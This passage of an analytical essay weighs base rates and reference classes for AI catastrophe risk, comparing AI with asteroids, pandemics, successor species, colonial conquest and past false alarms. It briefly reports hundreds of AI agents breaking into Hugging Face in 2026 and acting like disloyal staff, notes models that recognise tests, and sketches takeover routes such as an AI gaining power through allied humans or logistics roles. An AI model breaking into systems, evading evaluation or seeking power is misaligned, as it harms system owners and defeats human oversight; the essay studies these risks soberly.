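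Astronomers can't use a long-run average to predict whether a particular asteroid will hit, so they calculate its orbit. They report the danger on the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and depends on the chance of a collision and the energy it would release. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* says that an asteroid the size of a basketball court could explode like a one-megaton nuclear bomb, and one a kilometre wide would be tens of thousands of times more powerful.

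The Torino scale sorts asteroids into categories. It does not multiply probability by damage, as a calculation of expected deaths does. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that would destroy a locality, and level 4 means the same chance of one that would devastate a region. Levels 6 and 7 are for large asteroids that might cause a global catastrophe, and levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. NASA notes that the scale ignores how much time is left before a possible collision, although the scale's advice to governments takes this into account.

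Astronomers in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives its width as about 61 metres. Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032* puts the energy of an impact at 7.7 megatons, enough to wreck a city but not to threaten humanity.

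By the end of January 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of impact had passed 1% and it had reached level 3. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) notes that no asteroid had gone above level 2 since Apophis, a much larger one that briefly had an impact probability of almost 3% in 2004. On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a possible impact. The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). Within days it had fallen to 0.004%.

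This rise and collapse is normal, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). Suppose astronomers know from the first observations only that the asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, that every point on the line is equally likely, and that the Earth is somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 1 in 32, or about 3%, although the asteroid has not changed course. If the line then shrinks again and no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to zero.

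About 97 in every 100 asteroids with a 3.1% chance of impact should miss, so the 3.1% was not a mistake. The model of the orbit also passed a later test. By mid-2025 the asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, so astronomers looked for it again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was well within the margin of error of its predicted position. It will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre and will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

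NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it crashed DART, a 580 kg spacecraft, into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, more than the models had predicted. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that a European probe found a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos and hundreds of loose boulders, and that the asteroid now tumbles as it orbits.

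DART showed that a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid, but the method works only for small asteroids found well in advance. The impact changed the speed of Dimorphos by 2.6 millimetres per second. A change that small shifts an asteroid's position by at most a few hundred kilometres a year, and the Earth is nearly 13,000 km across, so the spacecraft may have to hit the asteroid many years before it would reach us. An asteroid 10 km wide has almost 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same impact would hardly move it.

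### What past catastrophes had in common

Nobody can calculate the path of the next pandemic, but there is a long record of deadly ones. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans from 1347 to 1353. The 1918 influenza infected over a third of the world's population and killed more people than the First World War.

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, used such records to estimate how often catastrophes of any kind happen. He prefers this to telling detailed stories about the future, which are usually too specific to be probable. He collected the death tolls of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and compared them with the world population at the time. Seventeen events killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. None was a natural disaster such as an earthquake, and Covid-19 falls well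 short of the threshold.

Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt also found that a catastrophe ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. This implies a 0.2% chance each year of an event that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over the next 25 years. Records of early disasters are poor, however, and the estimate for events that kill 10% of humanity is based on very few cases.

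The pattern must break down somewhere between a terrible epidemic and extinction, at least for the dangers that people have always faced. Killing everyone is ten times as deadly as killing a tenth of humanity, so if the pattern held, the chance of extinction would be 0.02% a year, or 2% a century. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and the chance of surviving that long at 2% a century is effectively zero. The base rate for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity is therefore little help in estimating the risk of extinction.

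Steinhardt also studied the causes of human disasters and of extinctions of other species. He concluded that whatever did damage on a global scale either started out large, like a shift in climate, or could grow large, as a virus does by copying itself and an army does because people can coordinate. Most new inventions can neither copy themselves nor coordinate, and Steinhardt counts it in AI's favour that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe by his definition.

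He still thinks AI has several of the dangerous features. An AI system can be copied, adapt quickly to new information, and work with other systems towards a goal, and it may seek power. He guessed that AI adds another 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe within 25 years that kills a tenth of humanity. Unlike the 5%, which comes from historical counts, the extra 10 points are a judgement. The history helps identify which properties of AI deserve attention, but it can't be used to calculate how much risk AI adds.

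The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had two of these features: they numbered in the hundreds and shared what they learned. They did not spread copies of themselves across the world's computers, which would have been more like an epidemic.

### Why an engineered pandemic is closer to AI

Natural pandemics probably can't kill everyone, and humanity's long survival supports this. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of hosts, and some people are usually immune or out of reach.

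That reassurance does not extend to a designed pathogen. Evolution favours viruses that spread, whether or not they kill, but a person who wanted to kill as many people as possible could select for both spread and lethality. No engineered pandemic has been confirmed, so we have no frequency to measure. Going 2,000 centuries without one is no reassurance, because the tools to make one are only decades old.

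Anyone estimating the risk has to reason from indirect evidence. Dutch virologists have altered a dangerous strain of bird flu so that it could pass directly between mammals. Laboratories have leaked smallpox and anthrax. At least fifteen countries have had biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet one employed about 9,000 scientists. Reading the first human genome took 13 years and cost over $500 million, but by 2019 reading one took less than an hour and cost under $1,000. Each fact bears on one step, such as whether someone has the skill or the motive, but none shows how often all the steps would occur together.

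The low death toll from biological weapons so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Most deaths in war come from a few enormous wars, and if biological attacks follow the same pattern, we should expect a long run of small attacks before a huge one.

The case for worrying about AI resembles the case for worrying about engineered pandemics. In both, the danger comes from new knowledge, the people or systems behind it can adapt to defences, and most of the historical record predates the technology. The 2023 signatories wrote only "pandemics", which covers both natural pandemics, whose frequency is well measured, and engineered ones, whose frequency is not. Few critics who object that AI has no track record say the same about engineered pandemics, though they should.

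Engineered pandemics are still easier to study than loss of control to AI. Biologists know how infections spread and can measure how deadly a pathogen is. Quarantine and vaccines work against both natural and designed viruses, though perhaps less well or less quickly against designed ones. A virus also cannot work out what its opponents are planning. The two threats overlap when a person uses AI to help make a pathogen.

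### Tegmark's incoming asteroid

In April 2023, a month before the statement on extinction risk, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) compared AI with an asteroid on its way to Earth. Tegmark asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave a large asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably rush to deflect it. He wrote that half of AI researchers in a recent survey gave AI at least the same chance, but that the most influential responses were denial, mockery and resignation.

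The title refers to the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect a comet, but celebrity gossip, lobbyists and politics get in the way. The film satirized the response to climate change, but Tegmark thinks it fits AI even better. He later told TIME that it was an excellent picture of "where we are right now and where we're headed".

Most of the essay restates common replies to the AI warning as replies to the asteroid. Some look foolish when applied to an asteroid, such as "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems". Tegmark also turns the argument that America must beat China to superintelligence into "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". He thinks the only winner will probably be the superintelligence, whichever country builds it first.

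The comparison is less fair to people who reply that there is no asteroid. Tegmark answers them by arguing that intelligence is a matter of processing information, which silicon can do as well as brains. That is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, but a superintelligence could arrive and do no harm, whereas an asteroid does its damage by arriving. Tegmark argues for the harm separately, saying that people wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it, because they were cleverer and had other uses for its habitat and horns. Someone can accept that superintelligence is coming and still reject the comparison with the rhino.

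Tegmark agrees that superintelligence could help to end disease and poverty if its goals match ours, so preventing it would mean giving up those possible benefits, whereas deflecting an asteroid would sacrifice nothing. Researchers also have no equivalent of DART, NASA's asteroid-deflection test, and Tegmark admits that they have no trustworthy plan for making superintelligence safe. Unlike astronomers, however, they can choose not to create the threat. Tegmark wanted a six-month pause on training the largest models to give safety work time to catch up.

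### What a percentage means

The two 10% figures in Tegmark's comparison mean different things, which weakens it. An asteroid follows known physics. When NASA gave 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth, that was roughly the share of possible orbits that ended in a collision, with each orbit weighted by how well it fitted the observations. ESA's own calculation peaked at 2.8%. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of impact and many of the rest gave it almost none, the natural conclusion would be that somebody had made an error.

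AI researchers have no accepted equation for calculating the risk of catastrophe from their observations. Each estimate is a degree of belief, based on arguments about what goals future systems will have and how people will respond. One researcher may say 10% while colleagues with the same evidence say 1% or 50%, and they cannot settle the disagreement by calculation. The survey that Tegmark cites also covered outcomes short of extinction, and most invited researchers did not reply.

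More observations of an asteroid also almost always bring astronomers into agreement within weeks, whereas researchers still disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI after several more years of AI progress, including the incidents of 2026. A forecast doesn't affect an asteroid's path, but a frightening estimate of AI risk may lead people to take precautions that make the estimate wrong.

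Physics gives astronomers a reason to trust their number. Experts on AI have no equivalent, but that doesn't show that 10% is too high, since the true risk could be well above or well below their estimates.

People who want action on AI reply that governments have never waited for a measured frequency. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without waiting for one to cause a pandemic. Under the Torino scale, governments may need contingency plans at level 6, when a large asteroid poses a "serious but still uncertain threat" and may be almost three decades away. But astronomers would have calculated a probability before an asteroid reached level 6. The biological weapons ban is the better precedent, because states agreed to it without such a calculation.

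Waiting for certainty can also use up the time needed to act. After 2024 YR4 faded from view in 2025, ground-based telescopes could not see it again until 2028. By then, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), it would have been too late to prepare a mission to redirect the asteroid if it had been heading for the Moon. The Webb observations settled the question two years earlier.

But the reply leaves open how much to do. Astronomers responded to a 3% chance of impact with more telescope observations, and nobody launched a spacecraft. For AI, the nearest equivalents are testing models for dangerous abilities and studying how they acquire their goals, though a model that recognises it is being tested is harder to observe than an asteroid. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction and requires little sacrifice is worth taking whether that risk is 10% or 0.1%. Halting AI development worldwide would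 require a far greater sacrifice, so whether to do it may well depend on which figure is right.

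## An ordinary invention or a more intelligent species

Astronomers agree about what an asteroid is, but people who estimate the risk from AI disagree about what kind of thing AI is, and they can't calculate a base rate until they settle that. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so someone who considers AI an invention will use a base rate of zero. Someone who considers it more like a new species, cleverer than ours, will compare us to earlier human species, none of which are left now that cleverer ones have appeared. This choice can move the estimate from almost zero to near certainty before anyone has looked at an actual AI system.

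### A hundred inventions and a dozen species

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander's post about the alien starship, compares the two records. Someone reassured by the historical record could say that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. An opponent could reply that a sapient species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Australopithecus* gave rise to *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. In Alexander's telling, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the base rate is about 100%.

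People on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and say that the only way to win is not to play. Alexander objects that anyone who relies on a base rate needs an argument for preferring it to the others, and he thinks Tyler Cowen had not given one.

A record of 0 out of 100, or of 12 out of 12, doesn't justify certainty about the next case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that if an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This assumes that every underlying rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the trials began. The formula gives 1/102, or about 1%, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for successor species.

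Someone who isn't sure which record applies to AI can take a weighted average. With 10% of the weight on successor species and 90% on inventions, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 93% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 10%. Other weights give very different answers:

| Weight on successor species | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 35% | 33% |
| 50% | 47% |

Even a person who is 99% sure that AI is just another invention gets about half of their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from the remaining 1% chance that it is a successor species. Alexander's estimate of 33% corresponds to a 35% weight on the successor species view, though he did not work it out this way.

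The weight on successor species, the only number in the calculation that doesn't come from counting, affects the result much more than the length of either list. Doubling it would raise the 10% in the table to 19%. If historians counted 200 major inventions instead of 100, the 10% would fall to 9.7%, and if there had been only six successor species, it would fall to 9.6%.

### What happened to earlier human species

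Alexander gives no source for the dozen successions, and he was making a debating point rather than presenting research on fossil humans. But the 93% accounts for most of the result, so it is worth checking.

For most of the past few million years, two or more kinds of human relative were alive at once, so human evolution was not a simple sequence in which each species replaced the last. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, for example, probably overlapped in East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years. *Australopithecus* is itself a group of several species. The count of "about a dozen" steps from *Australopithecus* to us is loose because it depends on how researchers divide the fossils into species.

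A species can also disappear without being killed off, by slowly evolving into a new one, much as Latin disappeared by gradually becoming Italian and Spanish. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), a study of reference classes for AI, finds it exceptionally rare for the emergence of one species to cause the extinction of another, excluding cases in which one evolved into the other. Many of Alexander's successions may be such cases. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years, according to figures that Freitas-Groff takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more intelligent relatives quickly killed it off.

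The best examples of Alexander's class are recent. Neanderthals and their Asian relatives, the Denisovans, vanished after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory, as did *Homo floresiensis*, a very small species from an Indonesian island. Researchers still dispute how far our ancestors caused these extinctions and whether they were more intelligent than Neanderthals. Our ancestors also interbred with Neanderthals, who were therefore partly absorbed, and most people outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

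If *Homo sapiens* caused all three disappearances, Laplace's rule gives a 4/5, or 80%, chance of extinction. But the seven other living species of great ape have also met a more intelligent species, and they have survived. Including them makes three extinctions in ten cases, which gives 4/12, or 33%. With a 10% weight on this class, the overall chance of extinction then falls from 10% to about 4%. Neither recount is a measurement, since even ten hand-picked cases are very few, but the 93% figure clearly depends on leaving out the survivors.

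Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem": the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas would hardly be pleased with the result. Gorillas still exist, but whether they continue to exist depends on what people decide. If our existence came to depend on AI in the same way, that would count as an AI catastrophe. But greater intelligence doesn't always bring power over others. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Freitas-Groff quotes, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. Nobody knows how large an advantage in intelligence is needed to gain that power, or what kind.

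### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff tried to do the exercise thoroughly, with several classes, dozens of estimates and explicit weights. The results are priors, meaning starting points that one should adjust in the light of more specific evidence. For extinction within 50 years of the arrival of superhuman AGI, five classes gave these figures:

| What AI is a case of | Average | Range of estimates |
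|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| A threatening invention | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| A product that may have a serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0–58.5% |
| An AI system like those of 2023 and earlier | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| A known threat of human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

The species estimates start with the spread of humans around the world. Between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, half of all species of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after people arrived, which suggests a figure of 50%. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for great ape species is an eighth of 50%, or about 6%. If the class is all 450 or so species of primate, the figure is about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff averaged such estimates with others for invasive mammals,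 such as predators that people brought to islands, each of which raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Even within the class of more intelligent species, then, someone still has to choose which animals count as intelligent, and that choice can change the estimate 450-fold.

Freitas-Groff counted only inventions that might have looked capable of causing something like extinction. The calculation uses a variant of Laplace's rule that gives more initial weight to rates near 0% and 100%. If none of n inventions has killed everyone, the chance that the next one will is 1/(2n + 2). A list of 81 threatening inventions gives 0.6%, while grouping them into nine broad categories gives 5%. The second estimate is higher only because the list is shorter. Freitas-Groff regards the figures for inventions as something like an upper limit, because they ignore humanity's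 long survival. However, the count of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

The class of known threats includes dangers such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Freitas-Groff expects the estimate from this class to be too low for AI, because killing every human by accident is very difficult. An AI system with a goal might look for survivors, which an asteroid can't do. The classes of products and of existing AI systems are much less informative. The harms that lead to car recalls are far smaller than extinction, and AI systems had killed so few people that no statistical curve fitted the data well.

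Freitas-Groff gave most weight to the species class, then to known threats, and far less to the others. An ordinary weighted average of all the estimates gives a 3.75% chance of extinction within 50 years. A geometric average, which in effect multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, gives 0.03%. Very small estimates lower the geometric average much more than the ordinary one. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric average is about 0.1%.

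The better average depends on what is uncertain. Many forecasters use geometric averages to combine several people's estimates of the same probability. But if the uncertainty is about which class AI belongs to, the ordinary average is the natural choice, because an event's overall probability is the sum of its probabilities in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. By that reasoning, 3.75% is the better summary of the study, although it depends heavily on the species class.

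The study gives a much higher figure for takeover than for extinction. Freitas-Groff estimated the share of resources now available to people that AI would control, using evidence such as humans' share of the land, the economic weight of governments and companies, and trends in automation. The averages ranged from roughly 16% to 26%. These figures are not the probability of a catastrophe, since people may gain from letting companies or machines manage resources for them. But they suggest that loss of control deserves at least as much attention as extinction.

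### Conquest as a reference class

Freitas-Groff considered including indigenous peoples who have vanished, but decided against it because much of the disappearance recorded in such counts was assimilation. Other writers use colonial conquest as a precedent. It is appealing because the victims were humans with armies, cities and governments, so they resemble us much more closely than mammoths do.

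*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects many examples of small groups gaining power over much larger societies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with only a few hundred Spaniards, then used the empire's own chain of command to rule its millions of people, whom disease and civil war had already weakened. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of peoples who resented Aztec rule. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used better ships and guns to control narrow sea passages and extract favourable terms from much larger societies.

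These cases are relevant to the argument in Noema that a superintelligence would first need its own mines, factories and power stations. Pizarro had no mines or factories in Peru, and took over those of the people he conquered. An AI system might likewise work through humans who thought they were gaining an ally against their rivals. The British East India Company gained power more slowly. It started as a trading firm and acquired an army, tax revenue and courts until it governed large parts of India. An AI system that people bring in to manage logistics or finance could gain power in a similar way.

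Some of what made conquest succeed has no counterpart in AI. European diseases killed a huge share of the native population of the Americas. A computer program carries no diseases, although it might help someone make them. The conquerors came from a distant society that could send more ships, whereas AI depends on the society it would be taking over. Developers can also try to inspect an AI's mind and retrain it, which the Incas could not do with Pizarro. Finally, the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Incas. Their conquest is evidence of what happens when one side is better organised and equipped, and a more intelligent machine may or may not have those advantages.

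A base rate is also hard to calculate from the essay's examples, because nearly all of them are successful conquests. But Norse settlers gave up on North America about a thousand years ago, Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, and Japan was never a European colony. A fair count would need every meeting between a stronger and a weaker society. It would also need a rule for deciding in advance which was stronger, because historians otherwise tend to notice an advantage only when it led to victory.

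Even successful conquests are weak evidence that AI would cause human extinction. Aztec, Inca and Aboriginal Australian people have living descendants, and most of the African countries that European states divided among themselves in the late nineteenth century were independent again within a century. Conquests have much more often killed a large share of the conquered population or taken away its control over its future, so they are stronger evidence for the risk of that kind of catastrophe.

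### The case for treating AI as an invention

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best defence of treating AI as an ordinary invention. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor a scientific breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

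Narayanan and Kapoor reject the ranking of species by intelligence on which the successor comparison relies. They argue that intelligence has no agreed definition that works across species, and that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as the latest of those tools. They say it should be compared with people who also have AI, rather than people without it, and they doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than humans who use it.

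They also expect AI to change the world slowly, over decades, however fast laboratories improve it. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and the benefits showed up in productivity figures only nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Progress is slower still where errors are dangerous. A program called AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human, but developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades, because a car can't safely learn through repeated crashes.

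Radiology offers some support for this. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them, a forecast he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and ended up with 55% more radiologists than before, according to Prospect (2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on safety methods from other kinds of engineering. Companies can audit AI systems, monitor them, give them access only to what they need, and install circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong. These methods limit an AI system's power, so they may work even if its goals are not quite right.

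None of this supports the 1% estimate from Laplace's rule. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, and they distrust any attempt to put a probability on it. They use past inventions to predict how AI will spread and how people can govern it, but they don't think such comparisons can give us a probability of extinction.

### Replies to the normal technology view

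The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, and Alexander is one of its authors. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to detect sepsis, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, and in one survey 76% said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

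The risk of catastrophe depends less on what doctors do with AI than on what AI companies and armies do with it. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use their own systems to speed up AI research, without the kind of approval a hospital board might require, and expects armies to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it works differently. That is understandable in an essay, but it excludes one of the places where an AI system is most likely to gain dangerous powers.

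*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, it does not follow that AI is a normal technology. This seems correct, because a slow process can still lead to something new. Human beings also took thousands of years to spread around the world.

The dispute about intelligence is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project jokingly compares the claim that intelligence can't be ranked to a claim that nothing can be bigger than a human, because a snake may be longer but thinner, and a balloon larger but lighter. But a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. The joke is a good reply to anyone who says that "superintelligence" is meaningless, but not to the more important claim that intelligence and power are different things, and that people can let a system become more capable without letting it become more powerful.

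Narayanan and Kapoor have made that claim partly testable. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say that experiments in which people give up a £20 bonus to charity don't settle the question of persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at the present human level. It argues that someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, whom skilled amateur forecasters later beat. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never claimed a fixed biological limit, and that better tools will raise human performance along with AI's. This makes their prediction harder to refute, because the standard AI has to beat keeps rising.

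In discussing how to control AI, the AI Futures Project compares ordinary computer security with espionage. A company can defend itself against common criminals with good passwords and filters, but an intelligence agency must also worry that its own staff may be disloyal. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face break-in. The agents behaved much as disloyal staff might, but the better monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have exposed them sooner.

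Kapoor and Narayanan have since made two concessions that narrow their claim. In September 2025 they wrote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems came to improve themselves repeatedly, although they doubted that this would lead to superintelligence. In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the economy in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought AI's dangers abnormal, because even its developers don't know what new abilities will emerge. They stressed that slow adoption was never their argument about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They think the risk of misuse depends on whether new abilities help attackers more than defenders. They want governments to strengthen society's defences, and they think trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands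 would fail, since rivals can match the leading models within months.

### Does the choice of class assume the answer?

People who group AI with past inventions assume that it will remain a tool, while those who group it with successor species assume that it will pursue its own goals and be able to act on them. Sceptics and worriers disagree about these assumptions, yet both can present their conclusion as a neutral base rate when they largely determined it by choosing which cases to count.

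Sometimes the same event is used to support opposite analogies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* includes a table of great upheavals, among them the printing press, the Black Death and the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed them all. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws on the same contact between continents for its stories of conquest. The exchange can count as an upheaval that humanity absorbed if one considers the world economy, but it was a catastrophe for the Aztecs.

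A base rate can also mislead people who choose the wrong level of generality. The AI Futures Project recounts that in early March 2020, Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its rapid spread, while "base-raters" trusted that most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time. The growthers were right, but the base-raters could have used a better reference class, that of new and highly contagious diseases, which have caused plenty of pandemics.

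Freitas-Groff accepts that people can play tennis with reference classes but doesn't think this makes them useless. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the range of results is informative in itself. Most of the classes do not support a better-than-even chance of extinction, so a person who thinks doom is nearly certain needs other arguments. Several of them give more than 1%, so it isn't only people multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss who have reason to worry. Using several classes also reveals what a high or low estimate relies on. In Freitas-Groff's study, concern about AI rises with the weight one gives to what humans have done to other animals. (There are still other candidates. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* proposes grouping AI with arrangements such as markets and bureaucracies.)

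The weights can also change with evidence. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* suggests watching whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it. Suppose someone gives successor species a weight of 10%, then observes something five times as likely if AI resembles a new species as if it resembles an ordinary invention. The odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9, so the weight rises to 36%. With the original figures of 93% and 1%, the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 34%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower it to 3%. People will still disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is, but that question is more specific than whether AI is more like electricity or *Homo erectus*.

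## Earlier predictions of catastrophe that did not come true

Critics of AI warnings also use past predictions of catastrophe as a reference class. They argue that people have often forecast the end of civilisation and have always been wrong, so the latest forecast is probably wrong too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) applies this reasoning to the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He was apparently responding to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

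Mueller's first example is poison gas. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, but the armies in Europe hardly used gas against each other in the Second World War. Soon afterwards H. G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand", and the diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in the world. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war", which would be nuclear. The Cold War ended about ten years later with almost no fighting. According to Mueller, the alarmists then turned to Japan, China and international terrorism, and as those fears faded they were left with AI.

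*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear of AI as only the most recent of many panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". Its examples include a 1964 New Republic article that announced an age of famine and the belief, common in the early 1970s, that the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people. The world's population is now about 8 billion.

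Some of these predictions were closer to the truth than the lists suggest. The war that people feared in the 1920s and 1930s did happen, and it killed more than 60 million people, though mostly not with gas. Famine had killed tens of millions in China only a few years before the New Republic article. Most of the predictions were about war or hunger, so they are weaker evidence about extinction than their number implies.

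The lists from Mueller and CSIS also leave out warnings that came true, so they can't show how often alarms are false. *On AI Doom*, an essay from 2026, gives the example of Covid-19. Specialists had warned for decades that the world was unprepared for a pandemic. In 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in stock, against an estimated need of 3.5 billion in a respiratory outbreak.

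The essay then considers which past alarms resemble the one about AI. Some members of the public were terrified that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but experts never took this seriously. Some people expect global warming to cause extinction, but most climate scientists do not. The essay concludes that only nuclear weapons have made experts fear for humanity's survival for a comparably long time. If so, the reference class has only one member, and any base rate calculated from it is very unreliable.

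### What survivors can count

If a prediction of extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. Suppose 1,000 planets each face ten alarms in turn, and every alarm has a 10% chance of being right and killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 350 planets survive. Historians on each of them can list ten predictions of extinction that all proved false. They could write the same essay as Mueller, even though the eleventh alarm is as dangerous as the first.

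This objection doesn't help much against the predictions listed here, however. The predicted gas war in Europe and third world war in 1985 did not happen, and either would have left plenty of people to record it.

The absence of nuclear war since Morgenthau's forecast is good evidence that the risk was not very high, but hardly any evidence against a lower risk that most people would still find alarming. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the chance of getting from 1979 to 2026 without one would have been under 1%, so his pessimism was almost certainly excessive. But if it had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war over the same period would have been 62%.

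Near misses are also evidence of how great the risk of war was. In September 1983, four years after Morgenthau's forecast, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Mueller takes the outcome of the Cold War as evidence that the international system was "quite stable". The outcome alone supports his view, but the false alarm suggests that luck played a part. Morgenthau's worry may therefore have been reasonable, even though he was wrong to call war inevitable.

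### Alarms that people acted on

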